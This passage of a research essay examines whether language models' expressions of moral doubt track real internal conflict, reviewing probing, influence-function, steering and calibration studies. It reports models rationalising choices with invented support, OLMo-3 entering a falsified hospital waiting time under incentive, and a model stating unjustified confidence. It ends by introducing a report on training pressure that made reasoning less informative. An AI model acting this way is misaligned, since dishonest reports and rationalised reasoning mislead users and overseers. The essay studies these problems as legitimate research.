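This experiment also helps test whether traces reveal conflict, because Esakkiraja and colleagues knew that something was pushing against the model's original choice. Two other language models, acting as judges, compared the steered traces with the originals. When the researchers pushed Qwen3-4B away from using a tool on one set of questions, the judges agreed on 73 of the 100 traces and classed 37 of these as having much more hedging or re-evaluation than the original. But when the researchers pushed the model towards using a tool, the judges put only 2 of 93 traces in that category and found invented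 support for the new choice in 53.

An opposing push can therefore make a model hedge, or make it rationalise without hedging. To show that the opposition caused the hedging, the researchers would also need to measure how much an equally strong but irrelevant push makes the model hedge.

Probe readings taken partway through a trace can also mislead. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint at one of the answers. The questions covered subjects such as science and algebra, not moral dilemmas. Using activations from before any reasoning, probes predicted which answers would switch to the hinted one. They did so about as well as a small language model that had read the whole trace. Other probes identified the hinted answer at the start and end of the trace, but did little better than chance in the middle. A researcher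 who looked for the child's influence only halfway through a trace might miss it, even if it affected the final choice.

### Decisions that form during the reasoning

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for a different non-moral decision. Qwen3-8B read a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.66, hardly better than the 0.63 of a classifier that saw only the conversation. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.98. Fine-tuning the model to answer without reasoning apparently taught it to decide immediately, since a probe on that version reached an AUC of 0.997 before the answer.

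The 0.98 figure may overstate how much of the decision formed internally, because the probe could have been detecting a conclusion the model had already written. Mendi and Bent therefore tested whether the content of the reasoning affected the decision. Cutting a trace short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing reasoning with neutral filler changed even more. Keeping the first half of the real trace brought decisions closer to those the model made with the full trace. This effect was modest but reliable, so the reasoning did contribute to the decision.

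These findings are compatible if models decide early when they can answer without reasoning, and later when they can't. Without reasoning, the original Qwen3-8B chose to speak almost every time, so it needed the trace to make a sensible decision. The models in Cox and colleagues' study could judge everyday behaviour about as well without a trace. A model might or might not need a trace to decide a hard moral dilemma. For the fraud case, a researcher could start by comparing the model's immediate choices with its choices after reasoning, over many variations of the message. If they nearly always matched, the model probably didn't make its decision in the trace.

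### The charge of moral ventriloquism

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* compares models' explanations with their choices without looking at activations. It uses more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth. Other language models placed each explanation on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale. The lowest two stages are about punishment and self-interest, the middle two about social expectations and rules, and the highest two about abstract principles.

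The judges put 86% of the responses in the top two stages, compared with about 20% of people according to the norms the paper uses. Asking the models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. The paper counts both results as evidence of moral ventriloquism, its idea that models have learned only the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning.

The comparison with choices is less damning, because the stage of the explanation and the stage of the choice were strongly associated overall (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). Mismatches were most common in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and least common in large models trained to reason. But assigning a stage to a choice is questionable. Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave, and people at the same stage could reach opposite decisions in his best-known dilemma, about whether a man called Heinz should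 steal a drug that could save his wife. Some apparent mismatches could therefore come from the scoring.

The paper also acknowledges that psychologists dispute the scale and that its highest stages resemble the kind of answer that alignment training rewards. The judges had similar training, so they may have favoured the same language.

The stages also don't measure doubt. A one-sided speech about human dignity could score 6, while a careful attempt to balance two workplace rules might score 4. The study is good evidence that models share a moral style, which is a reason to discount lofty language in a trace, but we can't tell from it whether a model that wrote about both sides was close to choosing either.

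### Whether deliberation changes the action

A better comparison checks the model's decision against its own judgement. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used 248 scenarios, half written by Claude and half by GPT, in which someone has a reason to break a moral norm. The model under test said what that person should do and, in a separate conversation, chose an action as that person. In one scenario, Dana works in the office of a hospital where emergency patients waited 38 minutes on average. Reporting an average below 30 would earn the hospital a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. OLMo-3 7B judged that Dana should enter 38, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

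In the scenarios where pressure seemed to affect OLMo-3, the model acted against its own judgement about 19% of the time with the incentive and 10% without it. The difference was borderline when Reblitz-Richardson counted choices, but clearer in the model's probabilities. Across all scenarios, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also showed an effect of pressure, but the test detected no effect in three other models.

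Reblitz-Richardson then asked OLMo-3 and Llama to think about what was at stake before acting. For comparison, the models restated the situation in detail without evaluating it, within the same length limit. Compared with restating, moral reasoning lowered the probability of the wrongful action by about 8 more percentage points in OLMo-3 and 35 more in Llama. The two figures aren't comparable, because OLMo-3 rarely finished reasoning within the limit. In OLMo-3, just naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the reduction.

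Testing Yuan and colleagues' explanation requires a control like this. If a model became more honest merely because its state kept changing as it wrote, restating the situation should have worked about as well as moral reasoning. It didn't, which suggests that the content of the writing matters too, at least on these scenarios. Both studies included OLMo-3 7B, so the choice of models alone doesn't explain the difference.

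The results don't quite show that deliberation brings a model back to a stable moral view. The model had originally acted without reasoning but had reasoned before giving its judgement, so its actions and judgements may have come closer simply because both now followed reasoning. OLMo-3's judgements also weren't very stable. When a scenario was reworded, the model chose a different option as right 30% of the time.

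Deliberation may also strengthen one consideration without weighing it against the others. In another 264 scenarios, following a written approval procedure would harm someone who wasn't present, and openly bypassing it would prevent the harm. Reasoning still made the models less likely to protect that person. With reasoning, OLMo-3 more often followed the procedure, and Llama more often contacted the approver, which followed the rule but came too late to prevent the harm. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose the protective action in 54% of the scenarios without reasoning and 25% with it.

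Llama's shift was only about a seventh as large as in the original scenarios. The harm may have partly offset the effect of the rule, which would be a sign that the model really weighed the two, but the two sets of scenarios also differed in other ways. Suppose the office worker in the fraud case mentioned that the staff handbook requires people to report theft. A model could write at length about the child while its reasoning mostly strengthened the effect of the handbook. Removing the handbook from the message would help show whether this had happened.

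### When a two-sided trace is evidence of conflict

A two-sided trace is better evidence of conflict if the model rarely writes one when it has no conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that conflict is present in half of all cases and that the model writes about both sides in 95% of those. If it also does so in 90% of the other cases, a two-sided trace raises the chance of conflict from 50% to only 51%. If it does so in 20% of the other cases, the chance rises to 83%. Gemma 3 27B habitually lists the pros and cons of each option, which suggests that its traces are closer to the first example.

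A researcher could estimate this for the fraud case by varying how ill the child is. If a model's reasoning traces reflect how much weight it gives each consideration, it should write little about the child when the child has only a cold. If it writes the same careful paragraph for a cold as for a serious illness, that paragraph is probably part of a template.

If the conflict is real, the chance that the model answers "report" when forced to choose should also rise after the paragraph on honesty and fall after the one on the child, whichever comes first. But a model might simply agree with whatever it has just written, so the researcher should also try a paragraph with an irrelevant argument, such as one about the colleague's taste in music. If that paragraph changes the chance just as much, the changes aren't evidence of a moral conflict.

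Deleting the paragraph on the child from the trace is a weaker test, because the model can still read about the child in the worker's message. In Cox and colleagues' study, replacing the whole trace with dots changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. A consideration could influence the choice even if the written version of it has no effect. To test the consideration itself, the researcher has to change the message or steer the activations.

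That test matters most when every forced answer favours reporting. A trace is poor evidence of a close call when the chance of "report" stays at 97%, but the child could still be a strong reason against reporting. If making the child's illness worse lowers the chance of an immediate "report", a trace that describes the child as a serious consideration and still recommends reporting is probably accurate. If the chance doesn't change, the paragraph on the child probably had nothing to do with the decision.

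## Tracing stated doubt back to training

If a model's careful paragraph about the child is part of a template, researchers can try to trace the template's origin by estimating which training examples made the words more likely. It also matters whether those examples taught the model to hedge about everything or only about hard cases.

### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates how much one training example raised or lowered the chance of a particular output. During training, software adjusts the model's parameters, the stored numbers it uses to compute its activations. Each example pushes the parameters in the direction that makes its own text more probable. Call that direction $g_z$ for a training example *z*, and let $g_q$ be the direction that would make the reply "I'm torn" more probable. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the example changes the logarithm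 of the reply's probability by about

$$\eta\,(g_q\cdot g_z).$$

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. Suppose a model has only two parameters and $g_q$ is (2, 1). Three invented training examples would then score as follows.

| Training example | Its direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy essay that ends undecided | (1.5, 1) | 4 |
| Cake recipe | (1, −2) | 0 |
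| Blunt advice column on theft | (−2, 1) | −3 |

With a step size of 0.01, one more training step on the essay would make the reply about 4% more likely, and one on the column would make it about 3% less likely.

The full method estimates what would have happened if an example had counted slightly more in the whole of training. Its score is

$$g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_z,$$

where *H* describes how sharply the model's error on all the training data rises as the parameters move in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of *H* shrinks any change that the rest of the data would resist. For a model with billions of parameters, *H* is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it or leave it out.

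The scores are only reliable for small changes to the training data. If ten thousand documents teach a model to hedge, each may get a modest score, and removing any one would make little difference. The scores also don't show how an example had its effect. A story about a sick child could make "I'm torn" more likely by increasing the weight the model gives to children, even if nobody in the story expresses any doubt.

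### Hedges about the model's own experience

Anthropic used influence functions to study how Claude Mythos Preview hedges about its own experience, not about ethics. When people ask about its experiences, the model often replies with something like "I genuinely don't know what I am". Anthropic found that these replies often traced back to training data about Claude's character, specifically material about whether models are conscious. Anthropic was not surprised, because Claude's constitution, a document describing how it wants the model to behave, is used at several stages of training and calls Claude's moral status uncertain.

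The hedges also traced back to other kinds of training data, including examples of models explaining their capabilities and describing themselves in relation to a task. Since the wording also varied, Anthropic concluded that the model wasn't only reciting a memorised script. The company considered some hedging appropriate because the model probably can't introspect reliably, but called the model's attraction to the topic excessive and "in some cases overly performative".

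Anthropic doesn't report how often the trace led to character data, or compare these replies with others. A plain statement such as "I'm an AI model made by Anthropic" would probably trace back to character data too, so a link to that data isn't evidence that a statement is false or empty.

The model also raises its uncertainty without being asked. Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns each between two copies of Mythos Preview, which were told they could act freely. Uncertainty was the main topic in half of them. One copy often opened by asking the other for an unrehearsed answer about its experience. In one conversation, a copy suspected that its own calm was "the equanimity-shaped thing I reach for because it's the mature-sounding position". It is hard to explain this doubt as only a response to a user's request. A learned way of speaking fits better, although a model that really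 represented uncertainty about itself might also bring it up.

The main lesson for moral doubt is that a developer's documents can apparently make a model hedge about a topic more than the developer thinks is warranted. The finding doesn't show that the model's moral hedges come from those documents. Nobody seems to have published a similar trace for "I'm torn" on an ethical dilemma, and the model could have learned its moral hedges from advice columns, philosophy or human raters.

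To trace hedging in the fraud case, a researcher would need to compare two versions of the question, one where the child is seriously ill and one where the child has a cold. The researcher could score each training example for its effect on hedging in the first version, then subtract its effect in the second. The scores in the table are invented.

| Training example | Serious illness | Cold | Difference |
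|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the assistant as humble and uncertain | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Letter from someone unsure whether to report a relative with dependants | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Story in which a character rejects a feeble excuse for theft | 0 | −3 | 3 |

The description of the assistant has the largest effect on hedging about the serious illness, but it doesn't help the model distinguish the two cases. The story helps the model distinguish them as much as the letter does, even though it never makes the model hedge more, because the model learns from it when not to hedge. A researcher who traced only the hedge about the serious illness would attribute it mainly to the description of the assistant and miss the story's effect.

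### Whether later models hedge less

Later Claude models don't seem to hedge much less about themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, summarised the findings on the next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.7, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* (2026). By his account, the model warned in 99% of interviews that its self-reports might not be meaningful because they came from training.

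In May 2026, Anthropic interviewed Claude Opus 4.8 about its circumstances, running about 40 interviews on each of 33 starting questions. The model cast doubt on its introspection in 95% of the interviews, suggested that its calm might be a product of training in 91%, and doubted whether human concepts applied to it in 76%. Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 compared how often models' summary opinions expressed concern that their self-reports were trained in. The share rose from about 20% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to about 80% for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic doubted that advanced self-awareness caused the rise and suggested that the training data might contain more discussion of the problem.

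Anthropic reports that the most frequent concern of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, was still the integrity of its self-reports. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* describes the model's hedging as similar to that of other recent models. There is less evidence on Claude Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the welfare assessment, which suggests no striking change.

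If a caveat appears in 95% of interviews, its presence or absence can carry at most 0.29 bits of information about anything else, and at 99% the limit is 0.08 bits. The caveat can still be true. If a model can't introspect reliably, the same warning is appropriate whether someone asks about its memory or its legal rights. But in moral dilemmas the reasons for doubt change from case to case, so constant doubt about whether to report a colleague would be wrong in at least some versions of the case.

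Some evidence from Opus 5 also suggests that hedging depends on the topic. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. So a model can be quick to doubt its self-reports and still fail to mention its doubt about other answers. This would fit a model that had learned to hedge on certain subjects, though it may also detect some kinds of doubt more easily than others.

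In longer interviews, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 objected to Anthropic's criticism of their hedging and maintained that the hedging reflected real uncertainty. But Mythos Preview consistently told Eleos AI Research that it wanted to hedge less. Training could have shaped any of these answers, just as it shaped the hedges, so the answers don't settle whether the hedging reflects a real conflict.

### What developers ask for on moral questions

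Developers also write guidance about contested moral questions. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to approach ethics without dogma, with the rigour and humility it would bring to an open empirical question. It wants Claude to hold calibrated uncertainty across ethical views rather than adopt a single framework. On divisive political topics, Claude should by default give balanced information and not volunteer its opinion. Anthropic also tells Claude not to be deliberately vague.

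OpenAI's guidance emphasizes neutrality more. Under the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, models should answer moral questions by giving relevant context, such as laws, social norms and cultural differences, generally without taking a stance. Clear violations of fundamental rights, such as slavery, are an exception. If a user asks for the model's opinion on a question where it should stay neutral, the model should explain that it aims to be objective.

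A model could follow OpenAI's guidance perfectly by writing a two-sided answer while having no doubt about the question, just as a judge with a firm private view can sum up both sides for a jury. Saying "I'm torn" goes further than neutrality requires, because it describes the model's own position. Anthropic asks for something closer to moral uncertainty, but its training can reward calibrated doubt only as far as the people or models grading the answers can recognise it. A grader can't tell from one thoughtful reply to the office worker whether the model would have expressed the same doubt about a child with a cold.

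Guidance doesn't reliably describe behaviour either. Himmelreich found that OpenAI's models do take a side on the trolley problem when asked whether diverting the trolley is permissible. Two-sidedness can also change between versions of a model. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. A model might do that because it gives those perspectives more weight, or because it has learned to mention them.

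### Training the words or giving the reasons

Some readers of Anthropic's documents have pointed out that a developer can make a model express uncertainty in two ways. It can reward uncertain answers and penalise confident ones until the model reliably hedges. Or it can explain why the question is uncertain and let the model examine the explanation without penalising it for disagreeing, in which case the model may come to share the doubt. The two models may produce identical sentences, but the second model's doubt would be connected to its other beliefs, so a good argument could change it.

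Anthropic's statements leave open whether it chose uncertainty as a trait for Claude or let Claude reach it as a conclusion. In the constitution, the company gives reasons for its position on Claude's nature and invites Claude to question anything in the document. Elsewhere, it has listed "genuine uncertainty about one's own nature" among the traits it might want Claude to have, which sounds more like choosing a trait.

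Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that the company currently wanted Claude to express an uncertainty that reflected Anthropic's own. Anthropic would also want Claude's answers to reflect any independent perspective it had. But Fish added that the company's training choices overwhelmingly shape these answers. If so, Claude's stated uncertainty is good evidence of what Anthropic thinks. To learn what Claude represents, a researcher would need evidence that its answer could have been different.

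Rewarding a model for expressing doubt may teach it to state doubt it doesn't have. In 2025, Berg and colleagues suppressed internal features associated with deception and role-play in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model claimed to have subjective experience much more often. One interpretation is that its usual denials were a performance. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) offers another, that suppressing these features might have changed the model's beliefs about itself rather than revealed them. The same ambiguity would arise if suppressing role-play features stopped a model from saying it was torn about the fraud.

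The distinction between rewarding the words and giving the reasons is also not sharp. A model that reads a thousand explanations of why ethics is difficult may learn to repeat them, just as another model learns to repeat the hedge. It would give better arguments for its doubt, but the doubt might be no more likely to change when those arguments stopped applying. A researcher could test this by rewarding one copy of a model for hedging, training another on the reasons for doubt, and then giving both a new fact that removes one of those reasons. For instance, the office worker might add that the employer has promised to keep the colleague on and recover the money slowly. If only the copy trained on reasons became less doubtful, the training method would have made a real difference.

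### Judging a specification with the values it taught

Mythos Preview has raised a related problem about its own opinions, writing, "If any spec-trained model would endorse any spec, my endorsement is worthless." On another occasion, Anthropic gave it the full text of the constitution and asked whether it endorsed the document. In all 25 responses, it said yes in the opening sentence and also pointed out that it is circular to ask a model to evaluate the specification it was trained on. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the issue in 13 of its 25 responses.

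Endorsing the constitution is evidently not automatic for every Claude model. When Anthropic put the same question to two smaller models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed the document in 48% of responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16%, though these models may have learned from earlier versions of the text. When Anthropic let Opus 4.8 edit the document, the model made changes consistent with its principles 89% of the time. Its most frequent additions included permission to share well-supported facts on controversial questions.

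A stricter test would show a model a constitution with some important principles reversed. If the model endorsed that version just as readily, its endorsement of the original would mean very little. If it rejected the altered version, that would show that its approval depended on the content, even though training had taught it which content to approve of. Stated moral doubt can be tested in the same way, by giving the model a dilemma with the reason for one side removed.

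### Why origin alone doesn't settle it

Learning to say "I'm torn" in training doesn't rule out that a model's doubt is genuine. People also learn when to hesitate. An instructor teaches a trainee pharmacist to stop and check when a prescription for a child looks too strong. This hesitation comes entirely from training, and it is useful because the pharmacist hesitates over some prescriptions and not others. If the pharmacist had learned to look doubtful about every prescription, that look would also come from training, but it wouldn't help anyone tell which prescriptions to check.

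Anthropic takes a similar view of its models' values. It points out that all of Claude's behaviours and values come from training in some form, and argues that a better question is whether a state or value is "deeply held". The signs it gives are that the value guides behaviour in new situations, survives challenge and reflection, and leads to aversion or frustration when undermined.

These signs work less well for doubt. A commitment to honesty should survive pressure. Doubt should survive a leading question or a change of wording, but it should disappear when a new fact removes the reason for it. If a model remained torn after learning that the child had fully recovered, its doubt would be robust, but it would have understood the case poorly. Mowshowitz makes a related point about Opus 4.7, whose answers about its welfare hardly changed when Anthropic framed the questions more positively.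 Anthropic counted that as robustness, but Mowshowitz thought the model might have learned what to say in this kind of interview.

Origin is still useful evidence, because the way a model learned to hedge affects what its hedges are likely to track.

| What training rewarded | What the model would probably learn |
|---|---|
| Hedging whenever a question sounds moral | The same hedge for a cold and a serious illness |
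| Hedging when people find a question hard | Doubt that follows human difficulty, even when the model's own choice is settled |
| Hedging when the model's own considerations conflict | Doubt that follows the model's own weights |

Rewarding the third kind of hedging would require a measure of the model's internal conflict, which nobody yet has. Methods for training accurate doubt mostly use the model's confidence instead. But a model might learn this kind of hedging indirectly. If it weighs moral considerations much as the people whose writing it learned from do, then the questions they find hard will often be ones on which its own considerations conflict.

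A comparison of a model before and after assistant training should therefore measure how much hedging varies from case to case, as well as how common it is. The invented figures below give the share of replies that express doubt about reporting the fraud.

| Model | Child has a cold | Child is seriously ill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before assistant training | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Assistant A | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
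| Assistant B | 90% | 92% | 2 points |

Training made both assistants hedge much more. Assistant A hedges too often about the cold, but its doubt still depends on the child's condition, while assistant B's hardly does. The researcher would still have to steer the model or compare copies with different weights to check whether assistant A's doubt follows its own weights or just a general sense of what people find difficult. For an open model such as OLMo, whose developer publishes the training data and intermediate versions, outside researchers could also trace which examples preserved the 30-point difference and which only made the model hedge more.

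## Training a model to state its doubt accurately

Rewarding a model for hedging on moral questions will make it hedge, but the hedges may not follow its own position. To get hedges that do, the developer has to compare the model's wording with a measurement, such as how often it recommends each option. In an invented example, a model recommends reporting the fraud 97% of the time when the child has a cold and 55% when the child is seriously ill. The table gives the faithful-calibration scores for three ways of replying, where "I'm torn" counts as a decisiveness of 0.5 and "Report it" as 1.

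| Way of replying | Cold | Serious illness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "I'm torn" | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Always "Report it" | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| "Report it" for the cold, "I'm torn" for the serious illness | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

A reward for hedging would favour the first row, while a reward for matching the measured frequency would favour the last. Copying people's hesitation is a third target. The models that Dickerson and colleagues trained on human kidney decisions learned roughly how often people hesitate, but very little about in which cases they do.

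### Hedges matched to repeated answers

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method that needs no answer key. The researchers ask a model the same question ten times. For each answer, they calculate the share of the other nine that don't contradict it. They then match that share to a hedge, using a table that reflects how people read probability words. For example, a share above 0.9 gets "certain", and one between 0.4 and 0.55 gets "possible". A second language model rewrites each answer to include its hedge, and the researchers retrain the original model on these hedged answers.

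They do this for every sampled answer, including the rare ones, so that the retrained model should keep giving each answer about as often as before. In a simpler version, they leave the answer unchanged and add a phrase such as "It is likely" at the end. The table shows the faithful-calibration scores for three models on a set of trivia questions.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for uncertainty | Retrained, hedge in the sentence | Retrained, phrase at the end |
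|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The larger OLMo model did almost as well on two other trivia sets (0.76 and 0.77), and its accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across the three sets.

These are large gains, but only two of the six retrained models beat the score of about 0.75 that a model would get by wording every answer with a decisiveness of 0.5. The example answers from Eikema and colleagues suggest that the hedges vary with the question. One model called it "very likely" that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else* and "unlikely" that its own guess about another film was right. A correlation between decisiveness and confidence would be better evidence than the average or the examples.

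The method would give odd results if applied unchanged to the fraud case. A model with weights of +9 and −7 recommends reporting 88% of the time, so most of its replies would describe reporting as "very likely" the right advice. The other 12% would recommend silence and, following the table, describe that advice as "almost impossible". The method would label both close conflict and near indifference "possible".

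### A filter that removed the doubt

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried something similar with percentages and at first made the model worse. The model, Gemma 3 4B, stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and used the number correct to set a confidence target, from 5% (none correct) to 95% (all correct). The preregistered plan was to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, so that it wouldn't learn false answers.

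The measure of success was the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. After training, this measure fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The registered rules required stopping at that point.

The filter had removed 893 questions, nearly all the ones with low confidence targets. From the rest, the model learned to say "95%" every time. When Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions instead, the measure rose to 0.774. A copy trained on the same answers with the confidence targets shuffled scored 0.501, so the gain didn't come from practising the format alone.

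This follow-up is weaker evidence than the registered test, because Cacioli devised it after seeing the failure and used only one model and one training run. The model also learned only two levels of confidence, giving 5% for about half of the test questions and 95% for nearly all the rest. It answered 22.3% of the first group and 77.1% of the second correctly. Its overall accuracy was still down, at 49.7%. On a general-knowledge test that wasn't in the training data, the measure rose from 0.535 to only 0.616.

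The targets depend on an answer key because they are based on counts of correct answers, though Cacioli describes them as coming from the model's own answers and not from an outside judge of correctness. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, its target was 5%, even though it was consistent. For a moral dilemma, the target would have to be the share of repeated choices that agree.

That target could fail in the same way as the filter. The models in Madur's study nearly always repeated their moral verdicts, so nearly every target would be close to 100%, and training on an ordinary collection of dilemmas could teach a model never to express doubt. The researcher would have to find dilemmas on which the model's choice varies, for instance by raising the sum stolen or making the child less ill until it does.

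### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning offers another route, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Developers usually reward a reasoning model only for correct answers, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 after its answer, and subtracted the Brier penalty, a proper scoring rule, from the reward:

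$$R = a-(q-a)^2.$$

Here *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *p*, and the expected reward is then

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2.$$

This average reward rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which would earn 0. The researchers proved that limiting the size of the penalty avoids this.

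The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers with similar stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Version | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
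|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Brier penalty added | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The penalty reduced accuracy very little and almost eliminated the calibration error on the trained task. On other tasks, the model's calibration error still averaged 21 percentage points, half its error before training. The training also made the model less likely to state high confidence in contradictory answers on different attempts. That matters for the fraud case, where one trace can end with near-certainty in favor of reporting the fraud and the next in favor of staying silent.

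The fraud case has no answer key, so a researcher could let *a* record whether the model makes the same recommendation in a fresh conversation. But the model can then lower its penalty by changing its recommendations. A model that recommends reporting 55% of the time and says so receives an average Brier penalty of about 0.25. If training pushes it to recommend reporting every time and to state 100%, the penalty falls to zero, but the model has become accurate by losing its doubt.

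Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish training that changes a model's descriptions to fit its behaviour from training that changes its behaviour to fit its descriptions. They recommend combining any reward for consistency with a second objective, such as staying close to a reference model, to prevent trivial solutions. In the fraud case, the researcher could score the stated doubt against the choices of a frozen copy and penalise the trained model for choosing differently from that copy.

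### Steering stated confidence

A model's activations may contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence lacks. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, recorded the share that were correct, and trained a probe to predict that share from the model's activations before it began to answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the predicted and measured shares was 0.80. Another probe predicted the confidence the model stated when they asked it only for a rating.

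The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would give roughly the same result, but probes for related properties can also look unrelated if their training texts differ. When the researchers compared ten directions for each property instead of one, the two sets were still almost as far apart as random sets. But when they found the directions by subtracting averages, the cosine reached +0.26.

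It fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and attribute it to the reasoning process. However, their prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activations before the model wrote anything, so the instruction to solve the problem may have caused the drop without any reasoning.

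To correct the ratings, the researchers added a direction for stated confidence to the activations, choosing its strength separately for each question. They took the target confidence from the accuracy probe and used tests on other questions to estimate how much steering would produce it. On maths problems, calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral 7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen2.5-7B. These are reductions by factors of about 4, 11 and 3, though the paper describes the improvement as four- to sevenfold.

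The results are averages over 50 steered ratings per question, so the single rating the office worker would see could be further off. The stated number now depends on an internal signal, but only because an outside program connects the two. The model hasn't learned to report anything, and its old ratings would return as soon as the program stopped.

A moral version could replace the probe for accuracy with a probe for how often the model recommends reporting. That probe would help with the question "How often would you recommend this?" Steering a reply to say that the child counts heavily would require a reliable probe for how much weight the model gives the child, and the probes for moral considerations haven't passed the checks needed for that use.

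### Training reports of decision weights

Only one of these methods trains a model to describe the weights behind a choice. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each of 100 invented characters, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Each character had random hidden weights from −100 to 100, which the models had to learn from the choices alone. Atkinson and colleagues later used this set-up.

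The researchers then used new choices to estimate how heavily each model weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the model to imagine making a choice and report only the weights it was using. Next they trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested the models on 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never been taught, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal.

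| Correlation between reported weights and weights estimated from choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the taught weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Taught weights, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Taught weights, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untaught weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untaught weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

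The trained models came close to the best correlation the researchers had seen for people, about 0.80. So the gain transferred to characters left out of the report training and to preferences that nobody had instilled.

The transfer to untaught preferences is harder to interpret than the other results. Nobody could have guessed Macbeth's taught preferences about condos, because their weights were random, but common sense is a fair guide to what a model will prefer in a cereal. Training on reports might have taught the models to guess more sensibly, or to use the scale from −100 to 100 better. Asking a different model to guess the same weights would help rule this out. Plunkett and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues that used this kind of control and found that models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models could.

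They don't claim that the models were introspecting. Learning the choices might also have taught the models to describe them without introspection. Atkinson and colleagues' attribution similarity could test whether the improved reports share a cause with the choices. The study also covers only choices between options with a few measurable attributes. Its correlations, like Atkinson and colleagues' faithfulness measure, ignore the overall size of the weights. A report of conflict has to include that size, because a conflict between +5 and −4.8 should not be reported as one between +0.5 and −0.48.

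### The Gemini 4 Argon accident

Training can also make a model's text less informative about what it is doing. Developers often penalise models for shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which such a penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

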